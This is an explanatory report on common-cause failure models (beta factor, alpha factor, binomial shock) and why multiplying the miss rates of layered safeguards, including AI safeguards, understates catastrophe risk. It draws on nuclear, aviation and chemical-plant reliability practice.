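# Common-cause failures and correlated AI safeguards in multiplied risk budgets

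## How a risk budget is divided, and when probabilities may be multiplied

A catastrophe budget is the largest probability of catastrophe that a society, regulator or company accepts over a stated period, divided among the parts of a system. Aviation authorities, nuclear engineers and chemical companies have long used such budgets, and some AI researchers now want them for AI systems that could cause large-scale harm. Engineers cannot run a system for a million years to see whether it fails once, but they can test a valve, or try a few thousand attacks on a filter, and combine the separate failure rates into an estimate for the whole system. When several defences stand one behind another, engineers usually multiply their failure probabilities. This assumes that the failure of one defence does not change the chance that the next one fails. But defences often fail together from a shared cause,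 and the multiplied estimate can then be too low by a factor of thousands.

In AI, the need for such a budget comes from a research programme called guaranteed-safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If it is an upper bound, somebody has to decide how large a probability is tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", ideally settled by collective deliberation. Such a criterion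 can be a curve that gives, for each size of accident, how many society permits per year. The catastrophic end of that curve is a catastrophe budget. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which works on the verifier, treats harm as a yes/no variable whose probability the verifier has to predict.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can supply the number. Testers who attack a model can find failures, but finding no more doesn't establish an upper limit on how many remain. They cite ChatGPT, which its developer evaluated for several months before users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

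### Adding, where any one failure does the harm

Suppose that a system has several parts and that the failure of any one of them causes the catastrophe. The probability that at least one fails is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

The chance that at least one part fails is no greater than the sum of the parts' individual chances of failure. Mathematicians call this the union bound. The sum can be too high but never too low, because it counts an event twice if two parts fail in it and three times if three do. The bound therefore holds whether or not the failures are correlated. With three parts that each fail 1 time in 100, the sum is 3 in 100. The exact figure is 2.97 in 100 if the failures are independent and 1 in 100 if the parts always fail together, so the sum overstates the risk by at most a factor of three.

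Yearly risks add in the same way. A society that accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over a century can allow a 1 in 100,000 chance each year. The total stays within that limit even if one bad year makes the next more dangerous, as long as each year's figure includes that added danger.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as expected harm and divide a total risk budget among a system's datasets, hardware and models. Each of the three has its own ceiling, and the ceilings add up to the total. They state that this split does not claim the three are causally independent, and adding the ceilings does not require them to be. They also want every component to stay under its ceiling throughout a run of time steps, with an allowed failure probability of δ for the run. One simple way to meet this target, using the union bound, is to allow each component at each step a failure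 probability of δ divided by the product of the number of components and the number of steps. For a δ of 1 in 100, three components and 1,000 steps, that is 1 in 300,000.

Some authors multiply the chances of success even here. If each of K steps goes wrong with probability at most α/K, the chance that all go right appears to be at least (1 − α/K)^K. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), on agents that act in a sequence of steps, states that this requires the bound on each step to hold given that every earlier step succeeded, which is a stronger guarantee than the ordinary one for a step taken by itself. Multiplying improves only slightly on the union bound. With α at 10 per cent and ten steps, it certifies a success rate of 90.4 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the union bound.

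The same arithmetic applies to errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof over n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, on the same condition about earlier steps. If ε is one in a million and the run has 10,000 steps, the chance of an error somewhere is up to about 1 in 100, which far exceeds a budget of one in a million for the whole run, however good the proof.

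### Multiplying, where every safeguard has to fail

A safeguard, or layer, is any component meant to stop a harmful event that the others have let through, and its miss rate is the probability that it fails when it is needed. Take a threat that arrives once a year and has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses 1 in 100. The usual calculation is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

and so the claimed risk is one catastrophe in a million years. Three quite ordinary safeguards have apparently produced a safety level that no single one could approach, which is why the method is so attractive. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general form: two redundant components that each fail at most 1 time in n fail together at most 1 time in n², if the failures are independent. One of their examples is a group of different AI models that screen the same inputs for malicious content.

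*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much a joint failure probability depends on independence. If ten safety techniques each fail 1 time in 10 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If each fails exactly when the others do, that probability is 1 in 10, and a single technique that fails 1 time in 100 would be safer than all ten together.

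The formula that is always correct uses conditional probabilities. Write A, B and C for the events that each safeguard misses:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The three separate miss rates may be multiplied only if the misses are independent, meaning that P(B given A) equals P(B) and P(C given A and B) equals P(C). Suppose the threats that get past A are unusual, B misses 1 in 10 of them, and C misses half of what gets past both. The joint miss rate is then 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the claimed 1 in 1,000,000. Each safeguard can still miss exactly 1 in 100 of all threats, so an engineer who tested each one separately, however carefully, would find the advertised rate. Those tests measure P(B), but the budget depends on P(B given A).

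Even if nobody knows how the safeguards depend on each other, their joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest single rate, because every event that all three miss is also missed by the best of them. In the example, this upper limit is 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure and would mean a catastrophe about once a century. The joint rate could also be zero, if no event ever defeats all three, but safeguards against the same threat tend to fail on the same cases. *Dependent Failures*, Zio's lecture slides on reliability engineering, shows that when a failure of one part makes a failure of the other more likely, the joint rate lies between the product of the two rates and the smaller rate.

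For three parts that each fail 1 time in 100, the two ways of combining look like this:

| How the failures overlap | At least one part fails | All three parts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same event | 3 in 100 | 0 |
| Independent | 2.97 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Always on the same events | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Not knowing how the failures depend on each other can change the middle column by a factor of three and raise the right-hand column to 10,000 times its value under independence. Assuming independence overstates the risk for parts in series, where any one failure is enough to cause system failure, and understates it for parts in parallel.

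The Reactor Safety Study, an early American assessment of nuclear risk also known as WASH-1400, took the geometric mean of the floor and ceiling as its estimate, which Zio calls the square root method. In the running example, this gives the square root of 1/1,000,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the multiplied claim and much more sensible, but Zio notes that the method has no proven theoretical foundation. It uses only the two bounds and no other information about the actual safeguards.

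Adding more layers does not solve the problem. Zio multiplies probabilities to show that a system needs fifteen parallel components, each failing 1 time in 5, to bring its failure probability below one in ten billion. He then connects them all to a power supply that fails 1 time in 100,000. The system now fails at least that often, which is 100,000 times the target, however many components are added. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) describes the same effect in the protection of particle accelerators, where even a small common-cause term can dominate the failure probability of two combined barriers.

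Real budgets usually involve both multiplying and adding probabilities. In the worked example in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, seven different combinations of failures could each cause the same condition. The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each combination, then adds the seven results. One combination consists of three failures with probabilities of 5 in 100,000, 4 in 1,000 and 5 in 10,000, which multiply to one in ten billion per flight. The total for all seven is about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, against a target on the order of one in a billion. The FAA warns that the assumed independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks for separate studies to confirm it, covering shared errors of specification, design, installation and maintenance. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated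 figure below one in a billion is not enough to show compliance.

### Layer of protection analysis

The process industries turned this kind of multiplication into a routine. Layer of protection analysis came out of the Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, Dow among them, in the 1990s. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes how it runs. The analyst starts from one hazardous scenario, such as an overflowing fuel tank, and estimates how often each initiating event that could lead to it occurs in a year. Each protection layer then earns a credit, its probability of failing on demand, and the analyst multiplies the frequency by the credits:

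frequency of the accident = frequency of the initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If the result exceeds a target frequency, the plant needs another layer or a better one. The running example is a calculation of this form, with an initiating frequency of one a year and three credits of 1/100 each.

The method counts a layer only if it is independent of the other layers and of the initiating event (*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, 2025). HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, presents the rules as a guard against dependent failures. A device that does not qualify may still be worth having, but it gets no credit when the probabilities are multiplied.

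It is easy to overlook that a safeguard must also be independent of the initiating event. Chambers gives the example of a terminal like the one at Buncefield in England, where a petrol tank overflowed in December 2005 and the vapour exploded. Ships fill the tank about 50 times a year, and an automatic gauge shows the control room how full it is. A high-level alarm runs off the same gauge. If somebody opens the valves to the wrong tank, an error that Chambers puts at 1 in 200 fillings, or 0.25 a year, the alarm can take its full credit of 1/10. That lowers the frequency to 0.025 a year, or once in 40 years. But if the initiating event is that the gauge sticks or reads low, the alarm fails with it and gets no credit, so a separate level switch has to stop the flow.

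Chambers also insists on adding up the risk from all initiating events, because some analysts size the protection for only the worst one. He typically sees three to five credible initiating events in a study. If five were equally frequent, protection sized for one would leave the plant with five times its target accident frequency.

*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* acknowledges that the independence rules are not always easy to meet in practice. Event trees, a related method, also require independence, which the paper says is often infeasible in complex systems.

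### Common-cause failure and coupling factors

Nuclear engineers have the most developed vocabulary for common-cause failures. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines them as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. The root cause is the reason a component failed, and the coupling factor is the shared feature that lets one cause affect all the components. An analyst needs to identify both, because a flood that disables one component will not disable its spare if the spare is on higher ground.

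On 11 March 2011, a common cause disabled the backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the backup diesel generators started as they should. Less than an hour later, a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded generators and electrical switchgear, much of it in the basements of the turbine buildings. Without power for cooling, the cores of three reactors melted. The root cause was the flood, and the coupling factor was the low position of the equipment. Multiplying the rates at which single generators fail to start would have missed this danger, because the generators did start. The backup power also broke the rule in layer of protection analysis that a safeguard must be independent of the event that creates the need for it, since the earthquake that cut off the grid also caused the tsunami.

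The IAEA looks for coupling between components that have similar designs, manufacturers, locations or surroundings, or that share testing and maintenance procedures. It treats fully diverse components as not susceptible to common-cause failure, but warns about different machines that contain identical parts. Zio also does not assume that such machines are fully independent. AI safeguards have their own coupling factors, such as a shared base model or specification.

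When engineers can identify a dependence, such as Zio's power supply, the IAEA advises them to include it explicitly in the plant model. Analysts make a statistical allowance for other shared causes, which are too varied or too obscure to list individually. The simplest allowance is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause fails the whole group.

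## The beta-factor model of shared failures

The beta factor came out of the first attempts to calculate the overall risk of nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission directed the Reactor Safety Study, the assessment behind the square root method, published in 1975. Scarce data left its calculations uncertain, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. The study made the "common mode" failure, an older name for common-cause failure, part of risk assessment. Stott, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, quote Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation, who judged the validity of the study's procedure for setting numbers for such failures "extremely weak".

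Karl Fleming had meanwhile found a simpler approach. He was working at General Atomic on the first risk assessment of high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society, and published the idea in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974). *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, reproduces its equations. An analyst divides a component's number of failures by its hours of operation to get a failure rate, λ. The analyst then uses the same operating records to find β, the fraction of those failures that were common-mode, and splits the failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ.

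### From β to a floor on the risk

The same split works for a safeguard that misses a fraction p of the threats it faces. It misses (1 − β)p for reasons of its own and βp because of a cause that defeats the whole group. Now put n such safeguards one behind another. A threat can get past all of them in two ways:

- Each safeguard fails for its own separate reason. These failures are independent, so their probabilities multiply to ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.
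- The shared cause occurs. It defeats every safeguard at once, so its probability is βp however many there are.

Adding the two gives Fleming's result for the whole stack:

joint miss rate ≈ ((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp

The result is approximate because the sum double-counts the very rare event in which both happen. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), industry guidance on calculating the reliability of safety equipment, gives formulas of the same form for two, three and N channels, with a note that only the first term "has fault tolerance". Adding safeguards shrinks the first term but doesn't change βp.

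In the running example, each of the three safeguards misses 1 in 100. If 5 per cent of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause, β is 0.05. The independent part of the miss rate is 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095, and its cube is about 0.86 in a million. Adding the shared part, 0.05 × 0.01, gives a joint miss rate of about 5 in 10,000, roughly 500 times the claimed one in a million. A catastrophe would occur about once in 2,000 years, and the shared cause accounts for 99.8 per cent of that risk.

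More safeguards barely help:

| Safeguards | Miss rates multiplied | Joint miss rate with β = 0.05 | Improvement over one safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 in 10,000 | none |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.90 in 10,000 | 16.9 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.01 in 10,000 | 19.97 times |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 5.00 in 10,000 | just under 20 times |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 5.00 in 10,000 | just under 20 times |

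The second safeguard provides nearly all the improvement, the third adds a little, and the fourth to the tenth make no measurable difference. A single safeguard has a miss rate of p, and a stack of any size has a miss rate above βp, so stacking reduces the miss rate by a factor of less than 1/β, which is 20 when β is 0.05. This limit doesn't depend on p, so it applies equally to good safeguards and bad ones.

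Reducing the risk from 1 in 100 to one in a million requires a 10,000-fold improvement, so β would have to be below 1 in 10,000. That would be very hard to show. Even a record of 10,000 failures without a single shared one would not be enough, since the engineer needs about 30,000 for 95 per cent confidence. The alternative is to keep β at 0.05 and improve the safeguards until each misses no more than 1 in 50,000. Most of the risk reduction that multiplication appeared to provide then has to come from the individual safeguards.

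β has a second interpretation, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, lecture slides on risk assessment, also gives: the probability that a failure is a common-cause failure, given that the component has failed. This connects the model to the conditional probabilities in the general formula for a joint failure. In the example, the second safeguard misses 1 in 100 of all threats but 5.9 in 100 of those that have already beaten the first. The third misses 85 in 100 of those that have beaten both, because by that stage most of the survivors are products of the shared cause. Multiplying 1/100 by 5.9/100 and 85/100 gives back the 5 in 10,000.

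The timing of tests also matters for physical equipment. A valve that has stuck open may go unnoticed until the next test, so the chance that it is out of order grows between tests. The 61508 Association shows that if engineers test three independent devices on the same day, the average chance that all three are out of order is twice the product of their separate averages, because the three chances peak at the same time. In the running example, that would raise the chance from one in a million to two in a million, which is tiny compared with the 500 in a million from the shared cause.

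Testing in rotation removes some of this effect and can also lower the floor. If engineers check every device as soon as they find a fault in one, they discover a shared fault sooner, and the Association divides the shared term for undetected faults by the number of devices. With three devices, that term falls from 5 in 10,000 to about 1.7 in 10,000. This helps only with faults that persist between tests and that a test can reveal.

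### How engineers choose β

Most plants have too few shared failures on record to estimate β from their own history, so they often use a checklist. The best known is in Part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Rausand describes how it works. An analyst answers about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as:

- whether the components are physically separate;
- whether they use different technology and have different maintenance staff;
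- how mature the design is;
- how well the plant trains its people and controls heat, humidity and access.

Each question has two scores. The analyst adds up the scores for every "yes" and looks up β in a table. β ranges from 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic solvers, which determine whether to shut a process down, and from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Govardhan Rao and colleagues explain that the standard also has a separate β for faults that automatic diagnostics detect.

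The lowest β in each range is above zero, so no set of answers allows an engineer to simply multiply the miss rates. Even a plant that scores perfectly on every question has to assume that 1 in 200 failures of its logic solvers is shared. At that β, the three safeguards in the example have a joint miss rate of about 5 in 100,000, which is 50 times the figure from multiplication alone. At the 10 per cent maximum for sensors, the joint miss rate is 1 in 1,000.

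A further adjustment depends on how many components have to work. A "1-out-of-3" system works if any one of its three components does, like the three safeguards in the example. In a "2-out-of-3" system, two must agree, so one faulty gas detector can't shut down a plant by itself. Both systems have the same shared term, βp, if every shared cause defeats all three components, but some shared causes defeat only two, which disables a 2-out-of-3 system but not a 1-out-of-3 system.

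Suppose engineers have measured β on pairs, and a cause that defeats two particular components also defeats the third half the time. All three then fail together from a shared cause with probability βp/2, or 2.5 in 10,000 in the running example. At least two fail with probability 2βp, or 10 in 10,000, because any of three pairs could fail. The plain beta factor therefore overstates the probability of shared failure by a factor of two for the 1-out-of-3 system and understates it by the same factor for the 2-out-of-3 system. Multiplying β by a correction for the voting arrangement fixes this but requires estimating another number.

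Field data on β are rare outside the nuclear industry. The largest collection for offshore oil and gas is in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment, and classified each as independent or shared. They looked only at dangerous failures that would go unnoticed until a test or a real emergency.

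| Equipment | Such failures on record | Of these, part of a shared failure | β the study suggests | β in the 2013 industry handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
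| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

Every β from the field is more than twice the handbook's value, and the one for fire dampers is four times as high. All seven exceed 10 per cent, the highest value the IEC checklist can give for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier predictions for redundant safety systems may be too optimistic, and note that the older numbers came mostly from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. With a β of 12 per cent, redundancy can improve on a single shutdown valve by a factor of at most about 8, compared with 20 at the handbook's 5 per cent. For fire dampers the limit is 5.

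The raw shares in the table are higher than these figures. Of the 795 failures, 211, or 27 per cent, belonged to a shared event. But an event counts as shared even if only two valves out of dozens fail for the same reason, whereas Fleming's model describes the failure of the whole group. The fire-damper figure rests on only 44 failures. Some installations had no shared failures for certain equipment and others had an excessive fraction, so an average β can be badly wrong for a particular site. Hauge and colleagues therefore offer their own checklists for each type of equipment, which an operator can use to adjust the average to local conditions.

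### Where the assumptions fail

In Fleming's model, a failure affects either one component or all of them. Real shared causes often don't make every component fail at once. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a room that becomes humid. The humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, but they normally fail at different times, perhaps far apart, so a technician may find the first failure before the second occurs.

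The assumption that a shared cause defeats every component matters little with two components, because a shared failure must involve both. With more components, Govardhan Rao and colleagues report, the original model predicts lower reliability than engineers observe. The same assumption is why the lower rows of the table of ten safeguards are flat. If some causes defeat only two or three safeguards, a fourth adds more protection than the table shows. Later models, such as the alpha-factor model, use separate fractions for failures of two components, three components, and so on.

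A second difficulty is that analysts usually keep β fixed when p changes. Suppose a manufacturer improves the safeguards in the example until each misses 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. With β still at 0.05, the shared term falls from 5 in 10,000 to 5 in 100,000, and the stack looks ten times safer. But the improvement may have removed only independent faults, for example by replacing parts that wore out at random. Shared failures would then still occur 5 times in 10,000, which is half of each safeguard's new failure rate, so the correct β would be 0.5. Analysts who keep β at 0.05 are assuming, without evidence, that the improvement also removed nine-tenths of the shared failures.

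The converse error is milder. Rausand points out that when an engineer reduces shared failures and enters a smaller β, the formula raises the independent failure rate to keep the total constant. Lowering β in the example from 5 to 1 per cent raises the independent miss rate from 0.0095 to 0.0099, though the independent faults have not changed. This has a negligible effect on the answer here, but Rausand warns that analysts often forget to compensate for it.

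The C-factor model, a variant, avoids this by defining the shared rate as a fraction of the independent rate, so that fewer shared failures mean fewer failures in total. It doesn't solve the manufacturer's problem, because the model still lowers the shared rate in proportion when the independent rate falls. Estimating the shared rate directly and calculating β from it would solve the problem, but that requires the data that engineers lacked in the first place.

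The model also treats the components as identical, with a single p, a single β and equal exposure to the shared cause. AI safeguards are rarely identical. Suppose β is 0.05 and three safeguards miss 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The model doesn't specify which rate β should multiply. Using the first gives a shared term of 5 in 1,000, which is impossible because the joint miss rate can't exceed the best safeguard's 1 in 1,000. Using the last gives 5 in 100,000, and using the geometric mean of the three, 1 in 100, gives 5 in 10,000. These answers differ by up to a hundred times.

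β does not cover failures that spread from one component to the next. NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, which Fleming helped to write, limits the beta factor and similar models to root causes that affect several components directly. When one component's failure causes another's, analysts generally model the link explicitly, as they would a shared power supply.

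### Why engineers keep it

The beta factor is the most common model of shared failure, and Govardhan Rao and colleagues found 20 versions of it. It is popular partly for practical reasons. Rausand notes that it has only one parameter beyond the failure rate, and that this parameter is easy to understand. An engineer can ask a maintenance crew what share of recent failures had a common cause and get a sensible answer, but few crews could say how often exactly four of ten detectors fail together.

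The main obstacle to using alternatives to the beta factor is a lack of data. Stott and colleagues compare the beta factor with the alpha-factor model and another model that tracks partial failures, and find the beta factor the least demanding of the three. Even the SINTEF study, which covered six offshore installations, found only 19 shared failures among fire detectors. Sorting these by how many detectors each event disabled would leave a handful in each class, so a finer model may replace one uncertain number with several.

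The objection about partial failures does not apply to systems with two components, the most common form of redundancy. For larger groups in which any one component suffices, Govardhan Rao and colleagues found that the model is conservative, which is the safer direction for an error. This defence does not cover 2-out-of-3 systems, where the plain model can be too optimistic, or improved components that are still assigned an old β.

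The model also doesn't need to be precise to be useful. NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) argues that risk assessment can tolerate errors of about a factor of ten. Component failure rates are rough anyway, and the 61508 Association says the rates for similar parts can vary by up to a factor of three either side of the norm. In the running example, any β from 1 to 20 per cent puts the joint miss rate between 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000. Even the bottom of that wide range is 100 times higher than the one in a million obtained by multiplying the three miss rates, which amounts to setting β at zero.

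## Models of partial group failures, and what plant records show

Fleming's formula has no term for a cause that disables only two safeguards out of three, yet most shared causes do not disable the whole group. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 405 common-cause events at American nuclear plants from 1997 to 2020. Of these, 69 (17 per cent) were complete failures of a group. In the rest, some components kept working or only lost performance.

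Engineers developed models for partial failures during the 1980s. NRC collected them in the *Procedures* that Fleming helped to write, which engineers usually cite as NUREG/CR-4780. A 1998 guide, NUREG/CR-5485, still supplies the formulas in NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook its staff use to judge how serious a failure at a plant was.

### The basic parameter model

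In the basic parameter model, an analyst gives each size of failure its own probability. Three safeguards need three numbers:

- Q₁ is the probability that one particular safeguard misses and the others are unaffected;
- Q₂ is the probability that a shared cause defeats one particular pair but not the third safeguard;
- Q₃ is the probability that a shared cause defeats all three.

Each safeguard belongs to two pairs, so its miss rate is p = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃. A threat can get past all three if they miss separately, if a shared cause defeats one of the three pairs and the remaining safeguard misses by itself, or if one cause defeats them all:

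joint miss rate ≈ Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃

Setting Q₂ to zero and Q₃ to βp gives Fleming's formula again.

To estimate each Q, an analyst divides the number of failures of that size by the number of opportunities for one. Suppose a plant has started three pumps together 1,000 times, and on two occasions exactly two of them failed from a shared cause. Every start tests three different pairs, so Q₂ is 2 in 3,000. Failure reports provide the number of failures but not the number of opportunities because, according to NRC's *Procedures*, failure databases generally don't record how often the equipment worked. Analysts have to infer that from the test schedules that plants must follow.

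The model also assumes that the components are interchangeable, so the probability that a particular group fails together depends only on the group's size. This reduces the number of probabilities needed for three safeguards from seven (three for single failures, three for pairs and one for the triple) to three, and for ten safeguards from 1,023 to ten.

### Models that use ratios

The multiple Greek letter model and the alpha-factor model use fractions of failures instead. An analyst can take the fractions from industry-wide records and p from a separate source, such as the plant's own tests.

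Fleming and A. M. Kalinowski published the multiple Greek letter model in 1983 as an extension of the beta factor. For three components it has two fractions. The first, b, is the share of a component's failures whose cause also fails at least one other component. Engineers write it as β, but it differs from Fleming's β because it includes failures of only two components. The other fraction, γ, is the share of those shared failures in which the cause fails all three. The probabilities are then:

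Q₁ = (1 − b)p

Q₂ = ½b(1 − γ)p

Q₃ = bγp

Each additional component adds another fraction to estimate. The fractions are difficult to estimate rigorously because they describe failed components, whereas failure reports describe events, and one event can include several failed components.

The alpha-factor model uses the events themselves. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, trace it to a 1987 paper by Mosleh and Nathan Siu. If nₖ is the number of events in which exactly k components failed, in a group of m, then

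αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Suppose a plant has recorded 100 failure events in groups of three components, of which 95 involved one component, 3 involved two and 2 involved all three. The alphas are the fractions of events of each size, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The NRC uses this model for all its own common-cause calculations. When plant owners prefer the Greek letters, analysts calculate them from the alphas.

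### A worked example

To turn alphas into probabilities, the analyst has to know how the plant tests its equipment. Many plants stagger their tests, which means that engineers test one component at a time and check the others only if it fails. The formulas for three components under staggered testing are:

Q₁ = α₁p

Q₂ = ½α₂p

Q₃ = α₃p

In the running example each safeguard misses 1 in 100, so p is 0.01. With the alphas above, Q₁ is 0.0095, Q₂ is 0.00015 and Q₃ is 0.0002.

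| How the threat gets past all three | Term | Probability | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate misses | Q₁³ | 0.009 in 10,000 | 0.4% |
| A shared cause defeats two, and the third misses by itself | 3Q₁Q₂ | 0.043 in 10,000 | 2.1% |
| One cause defeats all three | Q₃ | 2.00 in 10,000 | 97.5% |
| Total | | 2.05 in 10,000 | 100% |

The joint miss rate is about 205 times the claimed one in a million, and a catastrophe would occur about once in 4,900 years. Events that defeat two safeguards are more common than events that defeat all three, but they add little risk because the third safeguard still stops about 99 in 100 of those threats.

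In the multiple Greek letter model, the same numbers correspond to a b of 0.05 and a γ of 0.4. A shared cause accounts for 5 per cent of each safeguard's misses, but only 40 per cent of those shared misses are part of a triple failure. An analyst who entered the 5 per cent as Fleming's β would get a joint miss rate of 5 in 10,000, 2.4 times too high. NRC's *Procedures* still reports that the beta factor gives reasonably accurate results in some cases for up to three or four redundant components.

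The test schedule can matter just as much. Under staggered testing, each test of one component also checks for a failure of all three, so three component tests provide three such checks, while testing all three components at once provides only one. Two triple failures therefore imply a higher probability if the plant tested everything together. For the same 95, 3 and 2 events, the formulas for simultaneous testing give a joint miss rate of 5.7 in 10,000, nearly three times the staggered result.

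Databases often leave out which testing schedule a plant used. In *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (2026), Degonish, an engineer at the power company Vistra, calculated how this can affect estimates for pairs of emergency diesel generators that fail to start. His estimate of α₂ was 0.7 per cent when the formula matched the assumed schedule, and about half or twice that when he applied one schedule's formula to the other's records.

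### The shock model

The alphas describe how many components failed but not why a cause stopped at two. The binomial failure rate model provides a mechanism. From time to time a shock hits the whole group. In a non-lethal shock, each component fails with the same probability r, independently of the others, so the number of failures varies from one shock to the next. A lethal shock fails every component. Let μ be the frequency of non-lethal shocks, ω the frequency of lethal ones, and q the probability that a component fails without any shock. For three components:

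Q₁ = q + μr(1 − r)²

Q₂ = μr²(1 − r)

Q₃ = μr³ + ω

The model needs these four numbers however large the group is. Some are hard to observe. A non-lethal shock that happens to fail nothing produces no report, so analysts have to infer μ from the shocks that did cause failures. When a whole group fails, they also have to decide whether the shock was lethal or a non-lethal one that happened to fail every component. According to NRC's *Procedures*, engineers added lethal shocks because the original model tended to underestimate total failures of large groups.

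The worked example shows how much depends on that decision. One explanation of its numbers needs no lethal shocks: about 1 threat in 930 is unusual, and each safeguard misses such threats 4 times in 7. The other explanation is that lethal shocks cause nearly all the triple failures, while milder shocks cause the pairs. Both give 2 triple failures in 10,000, but they disagree about what happens when a developer adds safeguards:

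| Safeguards | Shared risk if no shock is lethal | Shared risk if lethal shocks dominate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1.1 in 10,000 | about 2 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.04 in 10,000 | about 2 in 10,000 |

At ten safeguards, the two explanations give estimates that differ by a factor of about 50. A record of three safeguards can't show which explanation is right, so any estimate for more than three depends on an assumption about the causes.

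### Thirty-three events a year, then three

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the NRC. Ma and colleagues give these totals for all types of component:

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete failures of a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
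| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The yearly rate of common-cause failures fell by a factor of ten. If plants really are preventing these failures, that is good for safety. But redundancy may not work any better, because an alpha is the shared fraction of failures, and that fraction would not change if single failures became rarer at the same pace.

For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107, so about 1 failure event in 93 disables both pumps. Hauge and colleagues suggested shared fractions at least ten times as high, 11 to 20 per cent, for offshore safety equipment. The figures come from different machines and counting rules, but a gap that large is a reason not to borrow a shared fraction from another industry.

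Shared fractions also vary between types of component within the nuclear industry. Analysts start from an average based on older data before looking at the recent record for a specific component. Ma and colleagues compare a separate average for each type with the single average that analysts had used for everything. The separate averages are 40 to 70 per cent lower for pumps and generators, 20 to 100 per cent higher for valves, and two to three times as high for strainers, which filter the water supply.

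Even a small shared fraction matters when three components back each other up. NRC's handbook gives the example of a plant with three emergency diesel generators, each with a probability of 2.7 in 100 of failing to keep running. The alphas are 0.986, 0.011 and 0.0035. Multiplying the three failure rates gives a probability of 0.19 in 10,000 that all three generators fail. The alpha-factor formula gives 1.23 in 10,000, which is 6.4 times as high. This ratio is much smaller than the 205 in the running example, partly because the generators are individually less reliable, which makes three separate failures more likely, and partly because α₃ is lower.

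If one generator has already failed, the handbook's probability that shared causes play a part in losing all three rises from 1 in 10,000 to 39 in 10,000. In its risk assessments, the NRC gives no credit for later tests that found the other generators working, though plant owners sometimes cite them. With a conditional probability this low, the other generators would nearly always pass, so a pass is weak evidence that the cause could not have spread.

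### Separating failures by cause

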